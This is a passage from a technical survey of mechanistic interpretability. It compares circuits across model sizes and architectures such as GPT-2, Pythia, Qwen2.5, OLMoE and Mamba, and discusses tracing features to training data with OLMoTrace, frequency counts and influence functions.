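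Behaviour can also change with size even when a model's parts stay the same. When a prompt labels cheerful film reviews "negative" and gloomy ones "positive", small models tend to label a new review by the labels' ordinary meanings, while large ones follow the examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reproduced this shift within Qwen3, where it had found the same parts at every size, and attributes it to changes in the relative strength of competing influences. A list of the smallest model's parts would therefore have been correct for the largest model but would not have predicted its answers.

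Researchers cannot compare a mechanism across model sizes when the smaller models are too weak to have it. Pythia-70M never learned indirect object identification, so it has no circuit for the task to compare with those of larger models. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and extra size brought little improvement on them. Larger models are least likely to develop new methods for such tasks. Tigges and colleagues think that trends may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

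A comparison on a harder task has to start at the smallest model that can do the task. If that model has 30 billion parameters, a researcher may have only one or two larger open-weight models in the same family, and probably a single training run of each.

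## Comparisons across architectures as designs change

Models in one family share a design, so comparing them across sizes cannot show whether a finding depends on that design. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds GPT-2, released in 2019, strikingly similar in structure to newer models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. All of them pass text through a stack of layers that add to a residual stream. But developers have since altered most of GPT-2's components, and interpretability methods often depend on the details of particular components.

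### GPT-2 small and the open-weight models of 2026

The table sets GPT-2 small beside designs that are common in recent open-weight models, though few models use all of them.

| Component | GPT-2 small | Recent open-weight models | What the change disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position coding | A learned vector added to each word's vector | Rotary coding, which rotates queries and keys | Experiments that swap position codes; reading a head's attention from its weights |
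| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Little, because the rescaling remains |
| Neurons | One set of input weights (GELU) | Two sets, multiplied together (SwiGLU) | Describing a neuron by its strongest activations |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | Shared between heads, or compressed | Ablating one head at a time |
| Neuron banks | One per layer | Many "experts", with a few active for each token | Patching, which can change which experts run |
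| Reach of attention | The whole text | Often limited or summarised in some layers | Finding heads by where they attend |
| Later training | None | Assistant training, often with reasoning | Tests that measure only the next token |

With rotary coding, a model rotates each query and key by angles that grow with its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the match between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ is

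$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\,k)$$

With rotary position coding, the match between a query and a key depends on the content of the two positions and the distance between them. GPT-2's attention sink circuit begins with the first position's code in the residual stream, so it can't exist in the same form in a model that adds no such code. Rotary coding also makes it harder to read attention from the weights as Elhage and colleagues did. They combined a head's query and key weights into one matrix, but rotary coding requires a different matrix for every distance.

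Like LayerNorm, RMSNorm divides the residual stream's entries by their typical size, but it does not subtract their mean first. Findings that depend on this rescaling, such as its contribution to self-repair, could therefore still hold in models that use RMSNorm.

A GPT-2 neuron computes $\mathrm{GELU}(w \cdot x)$, which never falls below about −0.17. A SwiGLU neuron computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

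If $g \cdot x$ is 4 and $u \cdot x$ is −3, a SwiGLU neuron's activation is about −11.8. A researcher who looks only at the texts with the highest activations would miss the texts that give such a neuron a large negative activation. Seth and colleagues had to approximate both SwiGLU and rotary position encoding to run contextual decomposition, one of their circuit discovery methods, on newer models.

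While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Grouped-query attention saves memory by making several query heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's models instead store a compressed vector for each token, from which every head computes its own keys and values. In both designs, unlike in GPT-2, heads have a common source, so an intervention on that source affects all the heads that share it.

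A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single bank of neurons with many smaller banks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major frontier open-weight model released in 2025 and 2026 uses this design. If a researcher patches an activation, a later router may choose different experts, so the patch can change which neurons run as well as their inputs. Fast approximations to patching can miss this because they estimate effects from small changes, which may not be enough to switch experts.

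Developers have also limited how much text attention covers. In a sliding-window layer, a head attends only to the most recent tokens, so an induction head there cannot copy from an occurrence outside the window. Sparse attention selects some of the earlier tokens. Zhipu AI adopted DeepSeek's version for GLM-5 in February 2026. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so researchers may have no list of attention weights to inspect.

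Reasoning training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. It complicates patching because the final answer depends on a long text that the model writes first. A patch may leave the next token unchanged but change the reasoning a hundred tokens later.

Despite these changes, some automated methods run on new architectures without modification, though their output doesn't always mean the same thing there. Seth and colleagues ran one method on GPT-2 small and on a Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi model, changing only the model's name. On a patching test, the circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour for both indirect object identification and greater-than. However, each circuit kept 70% of the model's components, so high recovery is less impressive. When the researchers set everything outside the indirect object circuit to zero, the circuit scored 0.70 in GPT-2 small, 1.00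 in Phi-2 and 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B.

### Grouped-query attention and the size of circuits

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh argues that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into a few heads, which would make many large models easier to study than researchers expect. He compared three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts such as the capital of France.

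Venkatesh scored every head by how much damage its removal caused, then removed heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of heads removed.

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall, same facts within each family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
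| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Some of these numbers are doubtful. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction test, so it had no induction ability for the removals to damage. Its 135 removals for factual recall are nearly all of its 144 heads. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight removals for factual recall, but its table gives one.

The main difficulty is that a removal is a larger intervention in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only two key-value heads, so removing one key-value head disables six query heads, half of the layer's attention. In the 0.5B and 7B models, it disables seven. The single removal on the indirect object task therefore disables six or seven query heads, compared with two to five in Pythia. If each removal on the induction task took out a different key-value head, the Qwen models lost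 14, 36 and 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the two Pythia models that could do the task. When removals are counted in query heads, a large difference remains only on factual recall.

That difference may have another cause. For both factual recall and indirect object identification, the head whose removal does the most damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B is in the first layer. If the first layer's attention prepares the input for all later layers, removing half of it would damage almost any task. Venkatesh removed heads from other layers as a control and found no harm, but this doesn't show whether the first layer matters for these tasks in particular. He also cites the fact that the same heads dominate on easy and hard facts as evidence for Qwen's circuits, but general damage would produce the same stability.

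Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the kind of control that Venkatesh's experiment lacks. On a sequence-continuation task, removing five chosen first-layer heads from OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points. Removing five other heads picked at random from the same layer lowered it by 58 points on average. Most of the drop therefore did not depend on which five first-layer heads were removed.

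The score gap between the right and wrong names was also unusually small in Venkatesh's models before ablation. It was only 0.41 logits in Pythia-1.4B, whereas Xu measured a gap of 4.00 in the slightly smaller Pythia-1B on similar sentences. An ablation therefore needs to shrink the gap in Pythia-1.4B by only about a third of a logit to count as destroying 80% of the ability.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer (the rule that divides text into tokens) and training recipe. For factual recall, he gave Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer. The experiment shows that deleting a shared component does a lot of damage, but it doesn't show that grouped-query attention makes circuits smaller. The 189-head circuit in a Qwen3 model also casts doubt on that claim.

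### One task in three models of similar size

Xu's main experiment tested whether the same kinds of heads matter for a task in different models. It used Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. OLMo and OLMoE have similar designs and training data, so they are a better test of the effect of experts than most pairs of existing models.

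Xu selected heads by where they attend. For indirect objects, Xu looked for the types of heads known from GPT-2 small, such as name mover heads, which attend to the name the model should output. Xu replaced the selected heads' outputs with their averages, recorded the change in accuracy, and compared many of the results with those for ten random selections of heads from the same layers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name mover heads | S-inhibition heads |
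|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The last four columns give the change in percentage points after removing each type of head. All three models scored the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. OLMoE's accuracy is lower only because it often preferred a word that was not a name. The models are therefore almost equally good at choosing between the two names, but a different type of head matters most in each.

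Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut the gap between the two names from 3.95 logits to 0.95. The heads strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but not enough to determine its answer.

Xu also tested three other tasks: greater-than, continuing sequences, and remembering who lives in which city. On greater-than, removing five heads from Pythia lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads didn't lower it at all. Removing the equivalent heads from OLMo affected the scores but barely changed the accuracy. On the city task, removing the selected heads from Pythia raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of these five heads mainly attended to the first position, as in an attention sink, and seem to have interfered with the task.

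Xu slightly overstates the differences in concluding that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main type of head with a similar effect. On the city task, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them reduced each model's accuracy by about two fifths. The general point still holds, since the results for the three models differ on the other tasks.

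Inferring a head's role from a single ablation can also be misleading. Xu concluded that Pythia's name mover heads correlate with the right answer without causing it, because removing them did no harm. But removing the name mover heads from GPT-2 small also did little harm, since backup heads took over. Something similar may have happened in Pythia, because removing its name mover and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model rank the wrong name above the right one.

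Xu's result for GPT-2 small is hard to reconcile with earlier work. The model gave the right name on 13% of prompts and preferred it to the wrong name on 57%, so Xu concluded that it cannot do the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, and the study that discovered the circuit found that the model preferred the right name on 99.3% of sentences. Xu chose names that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but GPT-2 may split some of them into several tokens, which could have lowered its score. Whatever the cause, the result is a poor reason to stop using GPT-2 small for this task.

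In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most on three of the four tasks. Xu suggests that other abilities in mixture-of-experts models may generally build on these heads, perhaps because such models need a stable way to pass on information about position. The evidence is thin, because all three tasks come from one training run of one model, and on greater-than, removing previous-token heads lowered the score by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for removing the task's own heads. Xu proposes testing the idea on other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX.

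### Circuits that serve every task

Comparing circuits between models makes sense only if each circuit describes how its model does the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this condition on two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and a Qwen3 model, using six tasks that included addition, indirect object identification and school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored all the parts of the model and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency as how much of each example's top 10% this circuit covered, and specificity as whether removing a task's own circuit did more damage than removing another task's. They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole banks of neurons as the parts, and then with single neurons.

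| Measure | Heads and neuron banks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Specificity: extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7–5.4 points | 26.8–29.4 points |

Each range covers two methods of finding circuits. At the level of heads and banks, much the same parts appear in every example of a task, but they also appear in other tasks. Single neurons are specific to one task but vary from example to example. Li and Subramani hoped that sparse autoencoder features might do better on both consistency and specificity, but in an early test on one Gemma model the features behaved much like neurons.

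In one Llama model, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were banks of neurons and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. These shared parts seem especially important, because removing them did more damage on most tasks than when Li and Subramani removed random parts of the same types. Some harm to many tasks is unsurprising, since removing whole banks is a crude intervention. Addition was an exception to the lack of specificity. Removing the parts that only its circuit contained cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

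These results make Venkatesh's first-layer heads look less like a circuit for any one task. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So if one team maps a circuit in GPT-2 small and another uses a different method on Qwen3, the circuits could look unrelated just because the methods differ.

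### Findings that hold in a different design

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) found a similarity between GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which differ in most of the components in the first table. The researchers intervened on each layer's attention and neurons, both by setting the output to zero and by replacing it with the output from another prompt. If replacing a part's output does more harm than zeroing it, the part probably carries information that the answer depends on. If zeroing does more harm, later layers probably need the part for some other reason.

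GPT-2 small ranked "Yahoo" first as the next word after "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", but 95th when the output of its first layer's neurons was replaced with their output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Such replacements had a much smaller effect when both prompts were about the same relation, such as citizenship, which suggests that these neurons carry information about the kind of fact requested. Guo and colleagues ranked them first of 24 groups for factual recall, but they ranked between ninth and thirteenth on standard measures of importance.

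Guo and colleagues also found an early channel of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The match is between whole banks of neurons, which is easier to achieve than a match between individual neurons or heads. Their method could also help settle the question about Venkatesh's first-layer heads. If deleting those heads ruined the answer but replacing their outputs with those from a similar prompt did little harm, the damage from deletion would probably be general.

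Mamba is a harder test because it is not a transformer and has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a running state $h$ and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input, $y_t$ is its output, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives and $B_t$ what the layer adds to it. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it. Information can therefore move between tokens in two ways, through the convolution or through the state.

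In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They used sentences with three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac hand over a necklace, and the model has to name Lucas as the recipient. The model was right about 96% of the time.

Patching and deleting layers both pointed to layer 0 (the first) and layer 39 as important. To find which layers move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave every layer's convolution the values from a prompt with different names. They then restored one layer at a time, choosing whichever helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layer 39, but only 18% included layer 0. So in most cases layer 0 mattered because of how it processed each token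 separately, though a simple deletion test would have made it look central to the circuit.

They also found that the convolution in layer 39 moves information about each name one position forward before the layer stores it. They could make the model output a different name by editing layer 39's input. Methods developed on transformers therefore worked, although the circuit found in this model is incomplete and has different parts from GPT-2 small's.

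Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared features in Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which have the same tokenizer and similar training data. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran them on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
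|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same network, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

The average was therefore only 0.02 lower when the architecture changed than when the seed changed. Neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between the two architectures. The features also appeared in roughly the same order, so a feature halfway through Pythia usually matched one halfway through Mamba.

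The averages somewhat overstate the similarity. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, these researchers did not subtract a random baseline. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each feature had twice as many candidates to match as in the comparison between seeds. The closest matches were mostly simple features that any model of English text would need, each responding to one word, suffix or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

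The same study found that Mamba's induction circuits resemble those in transformers, except that Mamba tends to write information about a token into its state at the next position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found the same shift in a larger Mamba on another task, so it is less likely to be peculiar to one model. In a transformer's induction circuit, a previous-token head also makes information about one token available at the next position, so the two designs seem to use a similar algorithm for induction with different parts.

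### Newer vision networks

InceptionV1 became a model organism partly because researchers could make sense of many of its neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested whether the same is true of newer and larger image networks. Participants saw images that strongly activate a unit, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. If they chose correctly, the example images had given them some idea of what the unit responds to.

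Across nine networks, neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, and the latest ones seemed to do worse.

The test covers only single units, so it doesn't show that newer networks lack interpretable features. They may store more of their features across several units. But it suggests that InceptionV1, whose neurons are readable, is a poor guide to how readable neurons are in general.

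### When to retire a model organism

Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE and Mamba can all identify indirect objects, as GPT-2 small can, but the parts that matter differ between models. GPT-2 small is therefore still a reasonable place to look for abilities or possible algorithms that other models might share. It is a poor basis for predicting which type of head will matter in another model.

GPT-2 small also remains useful for checking methods. When Guo and colleagues applied their analysis to the model's individual heads, the analysis picked out one in layer 9 that earlier research had linked to factual recall.

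Researchers should stop using GPT-2 small for questions about components it lacks. For example, it cannot show how a router chooses experts, or what happens when six heads share the same keys. They also should not use it as their only evidence for a claim about language models in general.

A replacement for GPT-2 small doesn't have to be large. Qwen2.5-0.5B has rotary position embeddings, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention in half a billion parameters, and OLMoE has mixture-of-experts layers and published training data. Neither has GPT-2 small's long record of known circuits, so researchers would have to map a few circuits in them before they could be as useful for testing methods.

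Pythia is a useful intermediate step because it has rotary coding but keeps separate keys and values for each head. If a finding holds in GPT-2 and Pythia but fails in Qwen2.5, rotary coding alone is unlikely to be the reason. The difference in training data could still explain the failure, as it could Venkatesh's results.

Venkatesh says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. GPT-2 small's design suits this test because it takes little compute to train and has 12 heads per layer. Using the same data, researchers could train several seeds with 12 key-value heads and several with two, which would match Qwen2.5-1.5B's ratio of query heads to key-value heads. They could then remove equal numbers of query heads from both groups and count how many must be removed before the models can no longer do each task.

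## Tracing features to training data

Researchers who compare Pythia with Qwen2.5 can't tell how much of any difference between the models comes from their training data. Similarly, a researcher studying a single model may know what a feature responds to and what it does, but not which training data produced it.

The final weights aren't enough to identify the training text that produced a feature. They are the sum of the starting weights and all the small changes made during training, and different changes can add up to the same total, just as 1, 2 and 6 have the same sum as 3, 3 and 3. Many different collections of text could likewise have led to much the same induction head.

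Some parts of a network also make sense only if you know how it was trained. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe neurons that respond to a single class of object. These neurons looked like a promising way to interpret networks until researchers found that they harm performance. Later work explained them as remnants of early training.

### Degrees of openness

How far outsiders can trace a feature depends on what the developer has released.

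| What the developer releases | Examples | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Mistral 7B | Infer what they can from the model |
| Weights and a description of the data | GPT-2, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Form hypotheses about the data |
| Weights and data | GPT-J | Search the data and count what is in it |
| Weights, checkpoints and data in training order | Pythia, OLMo | Follow a feature through training and repeat the run |

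Even a specific description of the training data may be little help in tracing features. Alibaba reports that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but nobody outside the company can check whether a particular sentence was among them. As of late 2026, developers of the leading open-weight model families generally describe their training data without releasing it.

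The order of the data matters too. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often certain facts had appeared in OLMo's training data by each stage of training. They could do this because the Allen Institute's tools rebuild the batches of text as the model received them. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was trained on the Pile, the same public collection used for Pythia, but the researchers had no accurate record of its batches, so they could count only how often each fact occurs in the whole collection.

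In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found that even Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to follow attention heads that form quickly. They retrained the four smallest models from the published recipe and saved checkpoints more often.

### Searching the training text

The easiest method is to run the finished network over its training data and collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly. This shows what the feature responds to, but it is weak evidence of where the feature came from. A feature for French will also respond to French text the network never saw in training. Biderman and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible features even from a network with random weights. Some of the structure researchers find may therefore come from the text rather than from training.

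Knowing what the whole dataset contains can be more informative, as with the dog breeds in ImageNet that probably explain InceptionV1's dog detectors.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute, starts from a model's answer instead of a feature. It finds passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from later training.

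The tool is fast because its developers sorted the training text in advance. Their index works like a dictionary with an entry for every position in every document, arranged by the text that follows. The search then takes three main steps:

1. For each position in the answer, the tool looks up the text from there onwards. If the corpus doesn't contain all of it, the closest matches are the entries just before and after the place where it would stand. The tool takes the longer overlap and discards any match that lies inside another.
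2. It keeps the matches that are least likely by chance, judged by how common their tokens are. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how relevant their words are to the prompt and the answer.

Answers of about that length took 4.5 seconds on average.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line of working appears in its later training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned the method from thousands of other problems and would have written the line even without seeing it.

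Short matches are even weaker evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, illustrates the tool with a short biography of Celine Dion. One match is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from a biography of almost any singer.

A document can also influence an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, every new name broke the match, and OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a standard measure of how highly a tool ranks the true source.

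### Counting how often a fact appears

Instead of looking for one source document, Merullo and colleagues asked whether the amount of relevant text predicts how a model represents a fact. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model should continue with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the model's internal vector for Miles Davis in a middle layer, and $o$ the final vector from which it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear formula takes the model from almost any musician to the right instrument:

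$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the vector for a subject, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that worked, and the researchers called a relation nearly linear if its score was above 0.9.

They did this for 24 relations, such as countries and their largest cities, at eight checkpoints of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B and in the finished GPT-J. To count how often the two halves of each fact occurred together, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data, which took 900 processors about a day. In OLMo 7B, relations were nearly linear once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. Whether the model reached the threshold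 early or late in training did not seem to matter.

The correlation between these counts and the causality score was 0.82, higher than for the subject's frequency or the object's frequency alone. This does not show that higher counts cause higher scores, because frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, and nobody retrained the models with a fact made rarer or more common. The counts also rise during training, so several checkpoints of one relation are not independent evidence.

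A model can also recall a fact without using a linear formula. Given five examples, OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the relation's causality score was only 44% and its pairs had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

The relationship can also be used to learn about training data that a developer has withheld. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo 7B to estimate how often a name or other object occurred in the training data, based on how linear its relation was and how confidently OLMo recalled the fact. When they applied the statistical model to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the language model's confidence and accuracy.

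Individual estimates can be far off. The Pile mentions Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the researchers asked GPT-J about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's. Weights therefore contain some rough statistics about the training data, but nothing precise enough to identify a source.

### The data just before a feature appears

With checkpoints and ordered data, a researcher can find when a feature appears and examine the training data used just before. This still leaves many samples to search. Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 text samples, so about a million samples separate two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

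The method also assumes that something in the recent training data triggered the feature, and there is evidence against this for at least one kind of attention head. Trott found that previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000 in Pythia models trained on the same data in different orders. These models had trained on different text just before the heads formed, so no particular batch can have been necessary.

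### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a network's behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. They are older than modern neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 1974 and describe their use alongside small models that were easy to interpret. For a training example $z$ and a measure of behaviour $f$, the formula is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,f) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

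where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss, or prediction error, on the training example. It gives the change in that error for a small change in each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average error on all the training data curves as the weights move. Where the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place, this factor shrinks the example's effect. Where the weights can move at little cost, it enlarges the effect.
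- $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$ is the gradient of the behaviour, which converts the change in the weights into a change in what the researcher is measuring.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its guess for the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the best guess is the average, 3. For the example 6, the gradient of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. If the behaviour of interest is the guess itself, its gradient is also 1, so the influence is 3. Counting the 6 twice adds one third to its weight in the loss, so the formula predicts that the guess will rise by 1, to 4. The real average of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75. The formula gets the direction right but the size only roughly right, because it assumes that the change is small.

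The calculation is much harder for a language model. The full Hessian for GPT-2 small would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it by treating parts of the network separately and building each part's matrix from two much smaller ones.

The derivation also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the error, which is not true halfway through training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that one sample's influence on another can change during training and even switch between helpful and harmful. They confirmed this in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and saw influence shift at known stages of development in language models. An influence score is therefore a prediction about one stage of training, and checking it requires training the network again.

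### Where Pythia's induction heads came from

Chen and colleagues did train again. In Pythia-14M, their test went as follows:

1. They chose the strongest induction head and the 1,000 training steps in which it mostly formed.
2. As the behaviour $f$, they used the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences.
3. They calculated the influence of all 1,024,000 training samples from those steps, considering only the head's own weights.
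4. They selected the 100,000 samples with the highest influence.
5. They trained the model again with the original settings and data order. In one version they blocked the selected samples from changing the weights, and in another they inserted extra copies of them shortly before the head normally forms.
6. They repeated both changes with randomly chosen samples.

Blocking the selected samples delayed or weakened the head, and adding copies of them made it form sooner. The random samples had little effect. The researchers found the same pattern in models of 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and for previous-token heads.

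Many of the most influential samples were repetitive: XML files with long recurring strings of code, mathematical text in LaTeX, database records, and nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". This fits what induction heads do. But the repetition of short phrases doesn't fully explain the samples' influence, because a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and similar subjects and variety, helped the head less than the selected samples.

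Repetitive text mainly affects how soon induction heads form. Ordinary text seems to supply enough repetition for them to form anyway, so the result does not mean that a few documents created the head. Samples with high influence were spread evenly over the training steps the researchers examined, although the head formed abruptly. Samples from earlier or later steps could replace those from the critical period. The head still developed when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples, and models with added or blocked data eventually reached similar scores.

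Samples selected for one induction head also influenced the other induction heads, about ten times as much as they influenced other kinds of head. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads grew stronger when the intervention weakened others, and one lost its role altogether. A researcher who monitored only that head would have overestimated the damage to the mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a small model can identify useful data for a larger one. They had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples for Pythia-14M and write programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text raised the induction score in all four models by 10–16%. In Pythia-160M the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, compared with 0.521 for text based on that model's own influential samples. The difference between 0.558 and 0.521 could be due to chance, but patterns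 from the smallest model's samples clearly also helped a model more than ten times its size.

In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, on nearly the same measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads produce the ability, but acknowledge that something else might explain both changes. For instance, repetitive text could also train other parts of the network to use earlier context. Induction heads also looked more important on this measure than on others, so the result provides little evidence about learning a task from a few examples.

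An earlier experiment at Anthropic found that repeated data can make models worse at copying text, which might seem to contradict the finding that repetition helps. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small portion repeated many times. When repeats made up 3% of the tokens and the rate of repetition was the most harmful one, some models copied text only as well as normal models a third of their size. They also had weaker induction heads, but their general predictions suffered much less than their copying.

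The two experiments involve different kinds of repetition. A network can better predict a text that repeats itself by looking back and copying. When the same document appears a hundred times during training, the network can memorise it, so looking back helps less. Counting repeated phrases in the corpus alone would not distinguish the two.

Biderman and colleagues distinguish an example's effect on one particular model from the effect it would have if researchers shuffled the data and trained again. Papers often confuse the two effects, which can differ because data that comes late in training has more influence. Chen and colleagues kept the original order when they retrained, so their deletions only show effects on Pythia's actual runs. Repeating the deletions with other seeds and data orders would show how far the result holds for such models in general.

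Nobody has yet run this test on a large model. Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The highest-scoring samples contained more abstract repetition, such as lists of similar search phrases and tables of monthly figures. Because of the cost, they did not retrain these models.

### Features and fine-tuning data

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to sparse autoencoder features. Chen and colleagues traced one feature in Pythia-70M to mathematical text in LaTeX and another to text with many line breaks. They gave these only as examples and did not retrain the model.

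In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) use a direction in the network's activations, such as an autoencoder feature, as the behaviour $f$. This lets them find the data that promotes a general trait, while older methods find the data that promotes one particular answer. They tested the method on models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data, and on real post-training datasets. It worked about as well as ordinary influence functions, and a simpler approximation was more than ten times faster.

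*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a simple formula that uses selected features to predict how likely a model is to refuse, then estimates how each prompt-answer pair used in fine-tuning changes that formula. The method separates a pair's effect on how active the features are from its effect on how strongly the model refuses when they are active.

Tracing features to training data doesn't always require an open pretraining corpus. A researcher can fine-tune an open-weights model on a chosen dataset, which gives a complete record of that stage of training. The origin of any feature the model already had will still be unknown.

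### The Pile's books and openly licensed text

Publishing training data exposes a developer to legal risks that keeping it private may avoid. The Pile included Books3, a collection of more than 190,000 books copied from a pirate site. In 2023 its host removed the collection after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Authors have since cited Books3 in copyright suits against companies including Meta and Anthropic.

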